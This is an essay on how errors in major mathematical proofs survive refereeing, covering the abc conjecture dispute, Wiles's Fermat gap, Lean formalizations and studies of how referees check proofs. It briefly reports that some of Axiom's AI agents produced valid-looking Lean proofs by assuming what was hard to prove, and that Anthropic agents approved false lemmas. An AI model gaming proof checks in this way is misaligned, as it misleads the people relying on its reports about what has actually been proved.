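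Simpson had also guessed that the original approach might work if one kept the laws for combining arrows exact and relaxed only the laws for identities. Henry proved a version of this in 2018. Chanavat and Hadzihasanovic went further in *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025). They constructed a model of homotopy types with explicit operations for combining arrows and forming identities, and with exact laws for many of the combinations.

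## The abc conjecture: experts who cannot agree on one step

Since 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix have argued that Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture breaks down at Corollary 3.12, in the third of its four papers. Mochizuki, who works at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), replies that they have misunderstood it. As of December 2026, the two sides still disagree. Nobody has found a counterexample to the conjecture, so the case differs from that of Voevodsky's theorem, which Simpson showed was false without being able to say which step of its proof failed.

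### What the conjecture states

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d = 30. For 3 + 125 = 128, d is also 30, because 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, but c is much larger than d.

There are infinitely many such exceptions. For example, 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ is one for every n, because 8 always divides 9ⁿ − 1 but adds only a single factor of 2 to d. The conjecture, which David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed in 1985, therefore allows a margin. As O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states it, for every ε > 0 only finitely many triples satisfy

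c > d^(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.4, the right-hand side for 3 + 125 = 128 is about 117, so this triple is an exception. With ε = 0.5, it is about 164, and the triple is no longer an exception.

### Four papers in an unfamiliar language

Mochizuki released the proof in August 2012 as four preprints totaling more than 500 pages. They set out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and depend on much of his earlier work. His plan for formalizing the theory lists fourteen earlier works or series of papers.

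Mochizuki's theory grew out of anabelian geometry, which studies when one can reconstruct a curve from a group that describes its coverings. In the essay *Fukugen*, Fesenko (2016), one of Mochizuki's main supporters, notes that the Japanese word *fukugen*, meaning restoration or reconstruction, often comes up in discussions of the theory. Even number theorists had to learn a new vocabulary of Hodge theaters, Frobenioids, prime strips and pilot objects before they could follow the argument.

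Three months after Mochizuki released his papers claiming a proof of the abc conjecture, O'Neil argued that it is an author's job to convince other mathematicians, and that until this happens there is no proof. Mathematicians held workshops on the papers in 2015 and 2016, but these did not lead to acceptance, according to the blog post *easy as abc* (2022). Slashdot's *titans of mathematics clash over epic proof of abc conjecture*, which reproduces part of a 2018 Quanta Magazine report, quotes two number theorists on the situation in late 2017. Brian Conrad knew of nobody outside Mochizuki's circle who would express confidence in the proof even off the record. Frank Calegari said that mathematicians were reluctant to claim there was a problem because they "can't point to any definitive error".

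### The inequality in Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 Scholze and Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Stix specializes in anabelian geometry. Scholze won the Fields Medal that summer and later asked for a machine check of one of his own theorems. In a report dated July 2018, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, Scholze and Stix concluded that there is no proof.

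Mochizuki turns the problem into one about elliptic curves, curves given by a certain kind of cubic equation. For the curve attached to a triple, let h measure size, counting repeated primes, so that 125 counts as three fives. Let D be a measure that counts each prime roughly once. Very roughly, h corresponds to the logarithm of c and D to the logarithm of d, so the conjecture follows if h is never much larger than D.

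At certain primes the curve also has a number q, whose size depends on how often the prime is repeated. The proof compares two objects, the q-pilot and the Θ-pilot (theta-pilot). The q-pilot consists of these numbers q. The Θ-pilot consists of their powers q, q⁴, q⁹ and so on, whose exponents are the squares of 1, 2, 3, up to a limit set by a prime ℓ. Corollary 3.12 is an inequality between the sizes of the two pilots.

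Scholze and Stix give an approximate formula for it. If ℓ = 7, the squares stop at 9. Writing Q for the size of q, the inequality becomes

−Q ≤ average of (D − Q), (2D − 4Q) and (3D − 9Q) = 2D − (14/3)Q

This rearranges to Q ≤ (6/11)D. For ℓ = 7, h equals 7Q/3, so h is at most about 1.27 times D. The real proof uses much larger primes, which bring the factor close to 1, as the conjecture requires.

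Without the squares, the average is 2D − Q and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 2D, which is true but gives no bound on h. Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning supports only this version of the inequality, which they call "essentially free of content".

### Whether two copies may be treated as one

A Hodge theater is a large package of data that Mochizuki extracts from the curve. The theory joins many of these packages by a Θ-link, which matches the Θ-pilot in one package with the q-pilot in another.

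Scholze and Stix point out that choosing a Hodge theater amounts to choosing a copy of the original curve. They therefore identify all the copies with each other in the obvious way, which gives them all the same scale for measuring size. Suppose q has size 5 on this scale. Then q, q⁴ and q⁹ have sizes 5, 20 and 45, but the link matches each of them with something of size 5. No single conversion between scales can do that. Leaving out the squares makes the comparison consistent but loses the useful inequality.

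Scholze and Stix knew that critics might find their simplifications of Mochizuki's proof too drastic, and they defended them at some length. Mochizuki had accepted some of them in Kyoto, but during the week he could not convince Scholze and Stix that the others were wrong. They also could not find where the proof needs anabelian geometry. Mochizuki's own theorem shows that the groups he uses carry the same information as the curves, so replacing curves with groups creates no new ways of matching them.

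Mochizuki answers that the copies must stay separate because the link between them respects multiplication but not addition. Squaring is a simple example. The square of 2 × 3 is 4 × 9, but the square of 2 + 3 is 25, while 4 + 9 is 13. Two copies of a number system joined by squaring therefore have the same multiplication but incompatible additions, and treating them as one system changes the problem.

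In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) explains how he hopes to use this to show that h is small. Raising a number to the power N multiplies its logarithm by N. An algorithm that could describe both copies in a common setting, using only what they share and with only a small error, would show that h and N × h are almost equal, which is possible only if h is small. For example, if 4h is at most h + 30, then h is at most 10.

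He concedes that finding such an algorithm looks hopeless at first, but gives examples where something similar works. If one keeps only remainders on division by 3, cubing a sum gives the same result as adding the cubes: (1 + 1)³ = 8 leaves remainder 2, and so does 1³ + 1³. Discarding some information makes the two structures compatible. Mochizuki believes that his theory does this for the elliptic curves in the proof, and that the "indeterminacies" it introduces add only a small error.

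In his first reply, *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018), Mochizuki complained that the critics offered vague doubts without rigorous proofs. The complaint is partly fair, because Scholze and Stix analysed a simplified version of the argument, and their statement that the problem would remain "with all subtleties restored" is a judgment rather than a proof. But a reader who reports a gap doesn't have to prove that nobody could fill it. If the simplification removes something essential, the author should be able to point to where the proof uses it. The difference between the two additions is a reason to keep the copies apart, but it doesn't by itself explain how the squares remain when one compares the sizes on a single scale.

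### A small step with a large context

The disagreement is narrow for a dispute over a 500-page argument. Both sides know which corollary is at issue and which factor would have to disappear, and the critics spent a week with the author. In the thought experiment of Irving and colleagues, a dispute about a long proof ends at an inference whose form the judge can check without knowing what the terms mean. Here the judge would have to know what they mean, because the validity of the inference depends on whether "the size of q" means the same thing on both sides. If it does, the squares must be removed; otherwise the comparison needs a further argument, which Mochizuki says Theorem 3.11 supplies.

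The definitions that decide whether the disputed step is valid are spread over hundreds of pages, and the two sides interpret them differently. Heawood could refute Kempe's proof with one map because everyone agreed on what a map and a colouring were.

A third reading has not resolved the dispute. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that the proof needs many distinct versions of the same arithmetic structure, but that Mochizuki never properly establishes that even two exist. In Joshi's view, Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that such versions cannot exist. Joshi (2024) had offered a completion of the proof in a paper marked as work in progress, but neither Mochizuki nor Scholze has accepted it.

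Most other specialists who have taken a public position side with the critics or regard the proof as not established. nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia, lists Corollary 3.12 as a conjecture from which abc would follow. The supporters, a minority, include people who have studied the theory for years. The 2018 Quanta report gave Fesenko's estimate that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had read the proof in depth and believed it. That figure is hard to interpret because people who find a theory convincing are more likely to spend years on it, and those who get stuck at Corollary 3.12 have little reason to go on.

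### Publication

The *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, the journal of Mochizuki's own institute, accepted the four papers in 2020. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, but the journal said he had taken no part in the review, which had lasted more than seven years. Two of his colleagues at the institute announced the decision. In a blog post, *Latest on abc*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, called it "completely unheard of" for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. Scholze said his judgment had not changed.

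The papers appeared in March 2021. Scholze then reviewed them for a mathematical database and wrote that the argument for Corollary 3.12 "is not a proof". A forum discussion, *Shinichi Mochizuki's ABC Conjecture and Replication Crisis in Maths*, quotes the review and notes that the database later replaced it with the papers' abstract.

An editor's paper can be correct, and journals usually keep the editor out of the review as a precaution. But outsiders rely on a journal's acceptance mainly as evidence that a disinterested expert was satisfied, and the connection to Mochizuki's institute weakened that evidence when readers most needed it. The referees' reports are not public, so nobody outside the process can see how the referees dealt with the objection. Other papers have meanwhile begun to build on the result. *Guides on the IUT theory of Shinichi Mochizuki*, a list of resources from the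 theory's supporters, includes a 2022 paper with explicit estimates that Mochizuki, Fesenko and three colleagues published in another journal. That paper's acceptance is not independent support for Corollary 3.12 unless its referees rechecked the corollary too.

### Lean enters the dispute

Mochizuki and a separate group in Japan have both started trying to write the theory in Lean. A proof assistant like Lean seems well suited to this dispute because it requires an author to say exactly when two objects are the same and which map identifies them.

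Mochizuki sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate. He writes that the theory's logic is simple and that a formal version would record it precisely, so nobody could misread it. His plan has five stages, the first of which covers the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. In April 2026 he and his collaborators were early in the first stage. They had "skeletal" code for its last part, but he did not consider the code detailed enough to release.

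That part begins from a statement he calls "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers. If Lean accepts the finished code, that will confirm that the corollary follows from this statement, but critics will still want to know whether the statement is true and whether its definitions match those in the papers. In the classification project, some of Axiom's agents produced valid Lean proofs by assuming what was hard to prove, so a formalization's starting assumptions matter a great deal. Mochizuki says that the first stage, properly understood, shows that the real interest lies in the second, the proof of Theorem 3.11.

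A section of his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) deals with the difference between "set-theoretic copies" and "universes", a part of the theory that many readers find obscure. After consulting Lean experts, he decided that the first two stages probably needed only ordinary Lean definitions, without a special formal treatment of set theory, which should make outside checking easier.

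The other group is Project LANA, based at ZEN University and led by Fumiharu Kato. It began preparations in 2023 and aims to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry and to verify IUT. Kato has written a popular book about the theory, so the project is not hostile to it. In an interim report presented on 17 July 2026, the group suspended judgment on whether Mochizuki has proved the abc conjecture. The university summarises the report in *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*.

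Many of the project's members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. Mochizuki's algorithm has several possible outputs, and the papers do not clearly explain how one of them is identified with the data that the input determines. They also do not clearly explain why two ways of calculating the size of the q-pilot are "tautologically equivalent". The group does not rule out a mathematical gap, but says the trouble may be its own lack of understanding.

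This is weaker than the verdict of Scholze and Stix, and it does not endorse their simplifications. Still, a group that set out to formalize the theory, and that talks to its author, got stuck in the same place eight years later. That is good evidence that the published text leaves out an explanation its readers need, whether or not Mochizuki can supply one. LANA plans to make the remaining questions precise enough to write in Lean. Neither project has released a formal proof of the disputed step yet.

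The conjecture itself may be settled another way. On the night of 7–8 December 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it and several stronger results, with very heavy use of the company's model Claude. As Yaycılı (2026) reports in *Riemann'dan 17 Gün Sonra Yeni İddia*, Alpöge has so far released only the statements of the theorems. The archive contains 41 Lean files with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of every proof. If the proofs appear and Lean accepts them, abc will be a theorem, but mathematicians will still not know whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

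## Fermat's Last Theorem: a gap the referees found

In 1993 Nick Katz of Princeton, a referee for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked about every line he could not follow, and found a gap before the proof was published. Wiles looked again and agreed that an argument was missing. Mochizuki has never conceded this about his proof of Corollary 3.12. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor repaired the proof in 1994, and in August 2026 AI agents at Anthropic proved the theorem again in Lean.

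### What Wiles had to prove

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote this in the margin of a book in about 1637, adding that he had a proof but no room for it. By 1993 mathematicians had seen many incorrect proofs. In 1847 Augustin Louis Cauchy and Gabriel Lamé each thought he had a proof, but both had assumed that the numbers they were using factor into primes in only one way. Ernst Kummer showed that this can fail. Among numbers of the form r + s√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). People produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year after a large prize was announced in 1908, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

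If a, b and c were a solution, the equation y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ) would define an elliptic curve, now known as a Frey curve. Gerhard Frey conjectured that such a curve could not be modular, and Ken Ribet proved this in 1986. Wiles set out to prove that every elliptic curve in a class that includes Frey curves is modular, which would mean that no solution exists.

The curve y² + y = x³ − x² shows what "modular" means. For each prime p, count the pairs x, y that satisfy the equation in arithmetic modulo p, and subtract the count from p. Then compare the result with the coefficient of qᵖ in this series:

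q × (1 − q)²(1 − q¹¹)² × (1 − q²)²(1 − q²²)² × … = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ + …

| p | Solutions modulo p | p minus solutions | Coefficient of qᵖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | −2 | −2 |

The two columns agree for every prime. The series is a modular form, a function with an unusual number of symmetries. An elliptic curve is modular if its counts match a modular form in this way.

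### The missing bound

Wiles announced his proof in June 1993, at the end of three lectures in Cambridge, after seven years of secret work. He submitted a 200-page manuscript to *Inventiones Mathematicae*, whose editor divided it among six referees. Nautilus' *How Math’s Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015) reports that Katz, one of the referees, and a French colleague, Luc Illusie, spent two months checking every step of Katz's section. Whenever they could not follow the reasoning, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent back a fix. In late August, one of Wiles's explanations failed to satisfy them. Wiles looked more closely and saw that Katz had found a real problem. At first it seemed easy to repair, but as he worked on it, other pieces of the argument began to fail too.

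The problem was an upper bound that Wiles needed in order to show that he had accounted for every curve. Number theorists attach to each elliptic curve a Galois representation, which records how certain symmetries of the algebraic numbers move points on the curve. Wiles started with a small part of this information that he could trace to a modular form. He then compared all the suitable representations that extend this part with those among them that come from modular forms. If the two collections are the same, the curve is modular.

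He had reduced this to comparing two numbers. The first is the size of a finite group called a Selmer group, which measures how much room there is in the first collection. The second is a corresponding measure for the modular forms. The first number cannot be smaller than the second, so Wiles only had to prove that it is no larger. Similarly, someone who has met twelve members of a club, and can prove that it has at most twelve, knows they have met everyone.

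Wiles tried to prove the upper bound with an Euler system, a family of linked algebraic objects indexed by prime numbers. Each object restricts what the Selmer group can contain, and enough of them together would limit it to the required size. Matthias Flach had constructed part of such a system, and Wiles thought he had extended the construction to the rest. But he had not shown that a family with all the necessary links exists. Without the bound, there might have been representations that do not come from any modular form, and the Frey curve's could have been one of them.

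This was a gap, since the bound is true and follows from the repaired proof. For months only the referees and a few friends knew about the gap. In December 1993 Wiles announced that the calculation of the bound was incomplete.

### The repair

Peter Sarnak, a friend at Princeton, urged Wiles to find somebody to work with, and Wiles phoned Taylor. They first tried small corrections to the existing method. When these failed, they spent the spring and most of the summer of 1994 looking for other approaches. In September Wiles was close to giving up. He took a last look at the argument to see exactly why it failed, and realised that he could use an approach based on Iwasawa theory that he had abandoned three years earlier.

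Iwasawa theory studies an arithmetic problem together with an infinite series of larger, related problems. Wiles and Taylor enlarged both collections by allowing extra possibilities at carefully chosen primes. They could control how fast each collection grew, and they proved that the two must match by combining infinitely many of these enlargements. This implied a match in the original problem, so they no longer needed an Euler system to supply the bound. They finished within weeks and published the proof in May 1995 as two papers in the *Annals*, totalling about 130 pages.

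### Why Katz found it

Katz had two months and another expert to help him. Six equal shares of the manuscript would have been about 33 pages each, so even if his was a good deal longer, the two of them could ask about every line. Wiles had to answer, and Katz could keep saying that he did not understand until Wiles gave him an argument he could follow. He did not have to show that the bound was false or impossible to prove. Deligne had a similar advantage when he found the mistake in Voevodsky's lemma, because Voevodsky was in the room.

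A busier referee might have accepted Wiles's August explanation. The point was technical, and Wiles was a leading expert who had already answered many other questions successfully. By Voevodsky's account, mathematicians stop checking in detail under conditions close to these. Katz refused to move on, which made Wiles re-examine something he had believed.

The exchange also depended on Wiles being willing to agree that there was a gap. Scholze and Stix asked Mochizuki the same kind of question for a week, and eight years later their dispute is no closer to being settled. If an author insists that the answer is already in the text, a referee can withhold approval but cannot make the author look for a repair.

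Dividing the manuscript did no harm here because the missing argument was inside one referee's share. All six referees might have missed a problem in how two sections fitted together, like the one with Kempe's colour swaps.

Katz's success makes some of the other failures look avoidable. A reader who had pressed Walter to explain, one type of group at a time, why his family of groups was closed would have had a good chance of finding the exception. But questioning could not have checked Mason's quasithin proof, because he never finished it, and the Kepler proof had twice as many referees as Fermat's, with far more time, who still could not get through all the material. The case is also weak evidence about ordinary papers, which usually have one referee and no worldwide audience waiting for the result.

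### A gap from 1965

Katz and the other referees of Wiles's manuscript, like most referees, had to take much of the older literature on trust. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, started a project in 2024 to formalize a more modern proof of the theorem in Lean, with £1 million of public funding over five years. The project also involved translating older papers into Lean, and one of them turned out to have a gap.

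The subject was divided powers, which are substitutes for the expressions xⁿ/n!. Such fractions arise naturally in calculus, where integrating xⁿ gives xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). They cause trouble in arithmetic modulo 5, for example, because 5 counts as 0 there and nobody can divide by it. A divided power structure supplies elements γₙ(x) that obey the rules xⁿ/n! would obey if the division were possible. For example,

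γ₂(x) × γ₃(x) = 10 × γ₅(x)

because (x²/2) × (x³/6) = x⁵/12, which is 10 times x⁵/120. Algebraic geometers use divided powers to build crystalline cohomology, one of the tools in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

In 1965 Norbert Roby published a proof that a universal divided power algebra exists. This algebra plays much the same role for divided powers as polynomials do in ordinary algebra. Chambert-Loir (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, explains that the algebra is fairly simple to define and that the main difficulty is constructing divided powers on it. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean*, report that while formalizing the theory at Buzzard's suggestion, they found a gap in this part of Roby's proof and closed it with a different argument.

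Roby's theorem is true, although New Scientist's *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof* (2024) called the problem an error. The gap still mattered, because mathematicians use the universal algebra to construct other objects that crystalline cohomology and Buzzard's planned proof depend on. Like Walter's false claim, it probably lasted so long because the theorem itself is true. Buzzard's talk the following spring, *Formalizing Fermat* (2025), listed holes in old mathematics among the project's surprises.

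The full proof of the replacement argument takes up dozens of pages on paper, and in December 2025 Chambert-Loir described its formalization in Lean as still in progress.

### Eleven days in August

Anthropic's agents, copies of Claude working in parallel, finished before Buzzard. They wrote about 13 million lines of Lean from 7 to 17 August 2026, building on existing work that included files from Buzzard's project. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people set some priorities but wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

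The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that maps theorem statements and the dependencies between them. Each agent could take one statement and prove it from the statements directly below it on the map.

This decomposed checking had a familiar weakness, because Prove2Me checked each proof separately and assumed that the statements the proof relied on were right. When it marked the theorem as proved, an agent warned the team that the whole had not yet been checked. The remaining task was to recompile everything from source, confirm that each proof established the statement assigned to it, and check that no dependencies were circular. The version that passed the recheck has 29,511 theorems, and two independent checking programs accepted it.

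The agents also reviewed statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early. But on the last day, one agent admitted that it had approved a false lemma that morning. Another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had "argued instead of computed".

That evening an objection exposed a second mistaken approval. The reviewer had cancelled a multiplication by r from both sides of an equation where this was not allowed. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock, so equal doubles do not guarantee equal times. A few hours earlier, an agent had caught and corrected the same kind of mistake in its own work. Neither lemma endangered the theorem, because Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on a false statement, so the reviews mainly saved the agents from wasting time.

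Buzzard compiled the code himself, on a 96-core machine lent by Anthropic, and confirmed that it proves the theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he explains that the main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 or more. A solution for any exponent gives one for each of its divisors, so only 4 and the odd primes need proof. Fermat proved the case of 4, and an earlier formal proof covers the regular primes, which Kummer studied and which include every odd prime below 37.

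### Comparing the code with the papers

Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem, and wrote that the Lean proof follows the early literature and "adds nothing". The proof suggests that the referees of the 1990s left no serious problem in the main line of the argument. It doesn't amount to a check of the *Annals* papers themselves, because the agents worked mainly from a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor.

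*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares selected parts of the code with the papers. For each part, one AI agent listed the similarities and differences, and a second checked the list against both texts. The code follows the same broad strategy as the papers, but many of its intermediate results are different. Some apply only to Frey curves, while the papers prove more general results. Others use different definitions. In the code, a curve is modular if its counts match the coefficients of a modular form, as in the table for y² + y = x³ − x². Darmon, Diamond and Taylor instead use geometric definitions, one of which requires a map from a curve built out of modular forms to the elliptic curve. Asher found no theorem in the code that connects its definition to the geometric ones.

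The differences Asher examined revealed no error in the literature or in the Lean proof. They do not weaken the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem's formal statement mentions only whole numbers and their powers. A reader has to check that statement, including the condition that a, b and c are positive, but can ignore how the code defines a modular curve in the proof.

The differences matter more to someone who wants to know whether the papers are correct as printed. A formal proof of a special case cannot reveal a mistake that affects only the general claim. If Axiom's agents had needed Walter's closure claim only for groups like PSL₂(121), they could have proved that much in Lean without ever coming across PSL₂(49).

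## Which errors get past referees, how often and why

Katz found the gap in Wiles's manuscript about two months after Wiles submitted it. Most of the other problems lasted for years, and some for decades. The table compares the six cases. The classification and Voevodsky's work have two rows each because each had two separate failures.

| Proof | Length | Who checked it | What was wrong | How long it stood | How it came to light | Did the theorem survive? |
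|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours (Kempe, 1879) | 8 pages | Story, before publication | Two colour swaps, each valid alone, clash | 11 years | Heawood drew a map on which the method fails | Yes, with a new proof |
| Classification: quasithin groups | 800-page typescript | No journal | Mason never finished the proof | 21 years from the 1983 announcement | Specialists knew, and Serre kept asking | Yes, with a new proof |
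| Classification: unbalanced groups (Walter, 1986) | One part of some 15,000 pages | Unknown | False claim that a family of groups is closed | 40 years | AI agents translated the proof into Lean | Yes, with a new argument |
| Kepler conjecture (1998) | 250 pages and 3 gigabytes of code and data | Twelve referees, for about four years | Nobody had ruled out a collision between balls | At most 12 years | Hales wrote a more detailed text | Yes, after a repair |
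| Voevodsky's theorem on presheaves | One paper | Several seminars | False lemma | About 7 years | Voevodsky lectured on it while Deligne checked each step | Yes, with a weaker lemma |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky on ∞-groupoids (1991) | One article | Unknown | False claim about diagrams | 7 years until a counterexample, 22 until Voevodsky accepted it | Simpson tested the theorem on the sphere | No |
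| abc conjecture (Mochizuki, 2012) | Over 500 pages | The journal's referees, for over seven years | Experts dispute Corollary 3.12 | In dispute since 2018 | Scholze and Stix questioned the author | Undecided |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Wiles, 1993) | 200 pages | Six referees | Missing proof of an upper bound | About two months | Katz kept asking questions | Yes, after a repair |

### Kinds of failure

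Three of the errors in the table are false steps, which are what a reader looks for when checking a proof line by line: Walter's claim about a family of groups, Voevodsky's lemma, and the sentence about diagrams in Voevodsky's article with Kapranov. Each statement is false on its own, and one counterexample is enough to show it, but mathematicians took 40, 7 and 29 years, respectively, to identify them.

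Kempe's proof uses two colour swaps that are each valid alone but cannot always both be made. His conclusion that he could make both is itself a false step, but people who each check only one swap will not see it. The Kepler proof had a milder problem of this sort, in which later arguments applied its main estimate to smaller regions than those it was stated for.

Sometimes part of the proof is missing, as with Mason's typescript, Wiles's upper bound and the collision that Hales overlooked. These gaps differ enormously in size, but all three are hard to find by checking what the author wrote, because the reader has to work out what the proof needs and then see whether it is there.

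Other failures come from relying on earlier work that nobody has rechecked. The classification left out the M₂₂ case because of a wrong number in an earlier paper. Roby's 1965 construction had a gap that people could not see if they read only the later papers that used the construction.

In the dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, Scholze and Stix understand the objects in Corollary 3.12 differently from Mochizuki, so they are not judging the same inference. More referees would not help much unless somebody first settled the definitions.

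The theorem turned out to be true in six of the eight rows. This is not very surprising, since mathematicians seldom spend years on a theorem without good reasons to believe it. The truth of these theorems also helps explain why the errors lasted, because using a true theorem gives nobody a reason to recheck its proof.

### What referees check

Most referees apparently do not check every step of a proof, but treating refereed proofs as a test of checking an argument in small steps assumes that they do.

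In March 2009 Geist and colleagues wrote to 27 editors of mathematics journals, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about how much a referee should check in detail, six said all the proofs and five said some. One of the six added that, realistically, they were happy to find a referee who checked some.

The editors also estimated what percentage of referees do a good job of checking correctness, and their answers averaged 52.3 per cent. The average was 61.3 per cent at top journals and 42.5 per cent at middling ones, but only four editors from each group replied, so the difference means little. These estimates are impressions that nobody had compared with actual errors in papers, but they suggest that editors knowingly publish some papers that nobody has checked well.

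One reason errors get past referees is that referees have limited time. The people Greiffenhagen interviewed, 87 editors and eight employees of publishers, said they spend roughly eight to ten hours on an average paper. For a 20-page paper, nine hours comes to 27 minutes a page, including the time needed to learn the definitions and write the report. Some papers get far more time. One interviewee remembered spending about six weeks doing nothing but refereeing one paper, and a referee's report described months of work on 53 dense pages.

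When asked how they check a proof, many of the interviewees began by saying that they do not read it line by line. One said they look for the skeleton of the argument and sort its steps into those that seem plausible and those they would have no idea how to do. They spend a long time on the difficult steps and never check some of the others. Another said that older referees who see a lemma they know how to prove will skip the author's proof.

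This is a sensible way to check whether a theorem is true, but a much less reliable way to check whether the printed proof works, because the referee may have replaced the author's argument with their own, or may just believe that an argument exists. Such a reader could easily pass over a claim like Walter's about his family of groups.

Smaller studies that Greiffenhagen summarises reached similar conclusions. In 2014, Mejía-Ramos and Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians, who differed over whether to check every detail and whether to trust certain authors. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians, who typically compared a result with what they already knew and checked it in detail only if it looked surprising or suspicious.

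Referees also take the author's record into account. One editor wrote to Geist and colleagues that almost nothing needs checking if the author is well known or a seminar has already gone through the results. Their paper also quotes an interview with a mathematician who described refereeing 50 pages by somebody famous. Approving the paper is the easiest thing to do in that situation, because the claims seem plausible, the referee is short of time and unsure whether their own knowledge is at fault, and the famous author will have to answer for any mistake.

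It is reasonable to give some weight to an author's reputation, because referees' time is scarce and an author whose earlier papers have held up is more likely to be right than one with no record. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study did not trust reputation blindly. They said that referees look harder when an expert moves into an unfamiliar area, and that some authors are known for sloppy papers. But one editor described a difficult case, in which a very good mathematician writes something technical, everybody believes the statements, and the proof is wrong in a deep and subtle way. Voevodsky's account of his own incorrect lemma is close to this case.

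Some referees certify that everything is correct. Others write that they did not check everything but are comfortable with the overall structure, or comment only on the first half of the paper. An editor who has already kept the author waiting a long time may accept such a report. Several editors thought refereeing at lower-ranked journals was almost non-existent. Another had noticed the opposite, because those journals often ask people who receive fewer requests and so have more time.

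According to Greiffenhagen, referees rarely find straightforward mistakes and more often run into passages they cannot follow. They ask about these, and the author usually fills the gap, though a few authors withdraw the paper. Katz's questions to Wiles are a famous example. This process works best on errors that make an argument hard to follow. Kempe's proof was easy to follow, so a referee who relied on getting stuck to find errors would have missed its mistake.

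Katz and Deligne checked step by step, and both found errors. Most published proofs are read selectively and partly taken on trust, then used for years. When an error survives refereeing, one usually cannot tell whether somebody misjudged the bad step or nobody read it, so the record of these proofs is weaker evidence about step-by-step checking than it appears to be.

### When mathematicians disagree about a proof

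Readers may disagree even when they all read the whole argument. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged short proofs. The mathematicians paid more attention than the undergraduates to how the lines were connected, but they sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was valid.

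Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and colleagues (2013) followed this up in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*. They showed 109 research mathematicians one short argument from undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement over its validity. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it still did so after the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised. They evidently had different standards for what a proof may leave out, and had not just overlooked something.

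The calculus argument shows that whether every step passes can depend on who is judging, but one example cannot show how often experts disagree about research papers, where they share more background with the author. Editors often consider correctness objective, so some are willing to ask the author to suggest someone who has read the article carefully, which they would not do when judging its importance.

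Geist and colleagues tried to measure how often referees agree. They used conferences, where each paper has several reports, because journals usually ask for only one. Their measure, kappa, is 0 if referees agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. For example, two referees who each accept half of all papers would agree on 50 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, that is 30 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.6.

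For the one purely mathematical conference, kappa was 0.78. For seven conferences in theoretical computer science, whose papers also contain theorems and proofs, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.56. Two journals in neuroscience and two conferences in information science averaged 0.13.

This agreement may not be good news for mathematics, because the referees were deciding whether to accept a paper and may have agreed mainly about which results were interesting. Conference referees have three or four weeks, and programme committees tolerate reports in which the referee admits to not checking the details. Löwe, one of the three authors, later concluded that agreement among referees cannot show whether mathematical knowledge is exceptionally secure.

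Many mathematicians therefore wait for several experts to say they have checked a proof before relying on it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) defends this habit, arguing that experts with different backgrounds check in different ways, so each additional one makes a serious error less likely. Additional experts help more when they look in different places. If three experts each had an independent 50% chance of missing an error, all three would miss it one time in eight. But if the step looks so familiar that none of them checks it, the second and third add almost nothing. Several seminars studied Voevodsky's paper without finding the false lemma.

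### Counting errors

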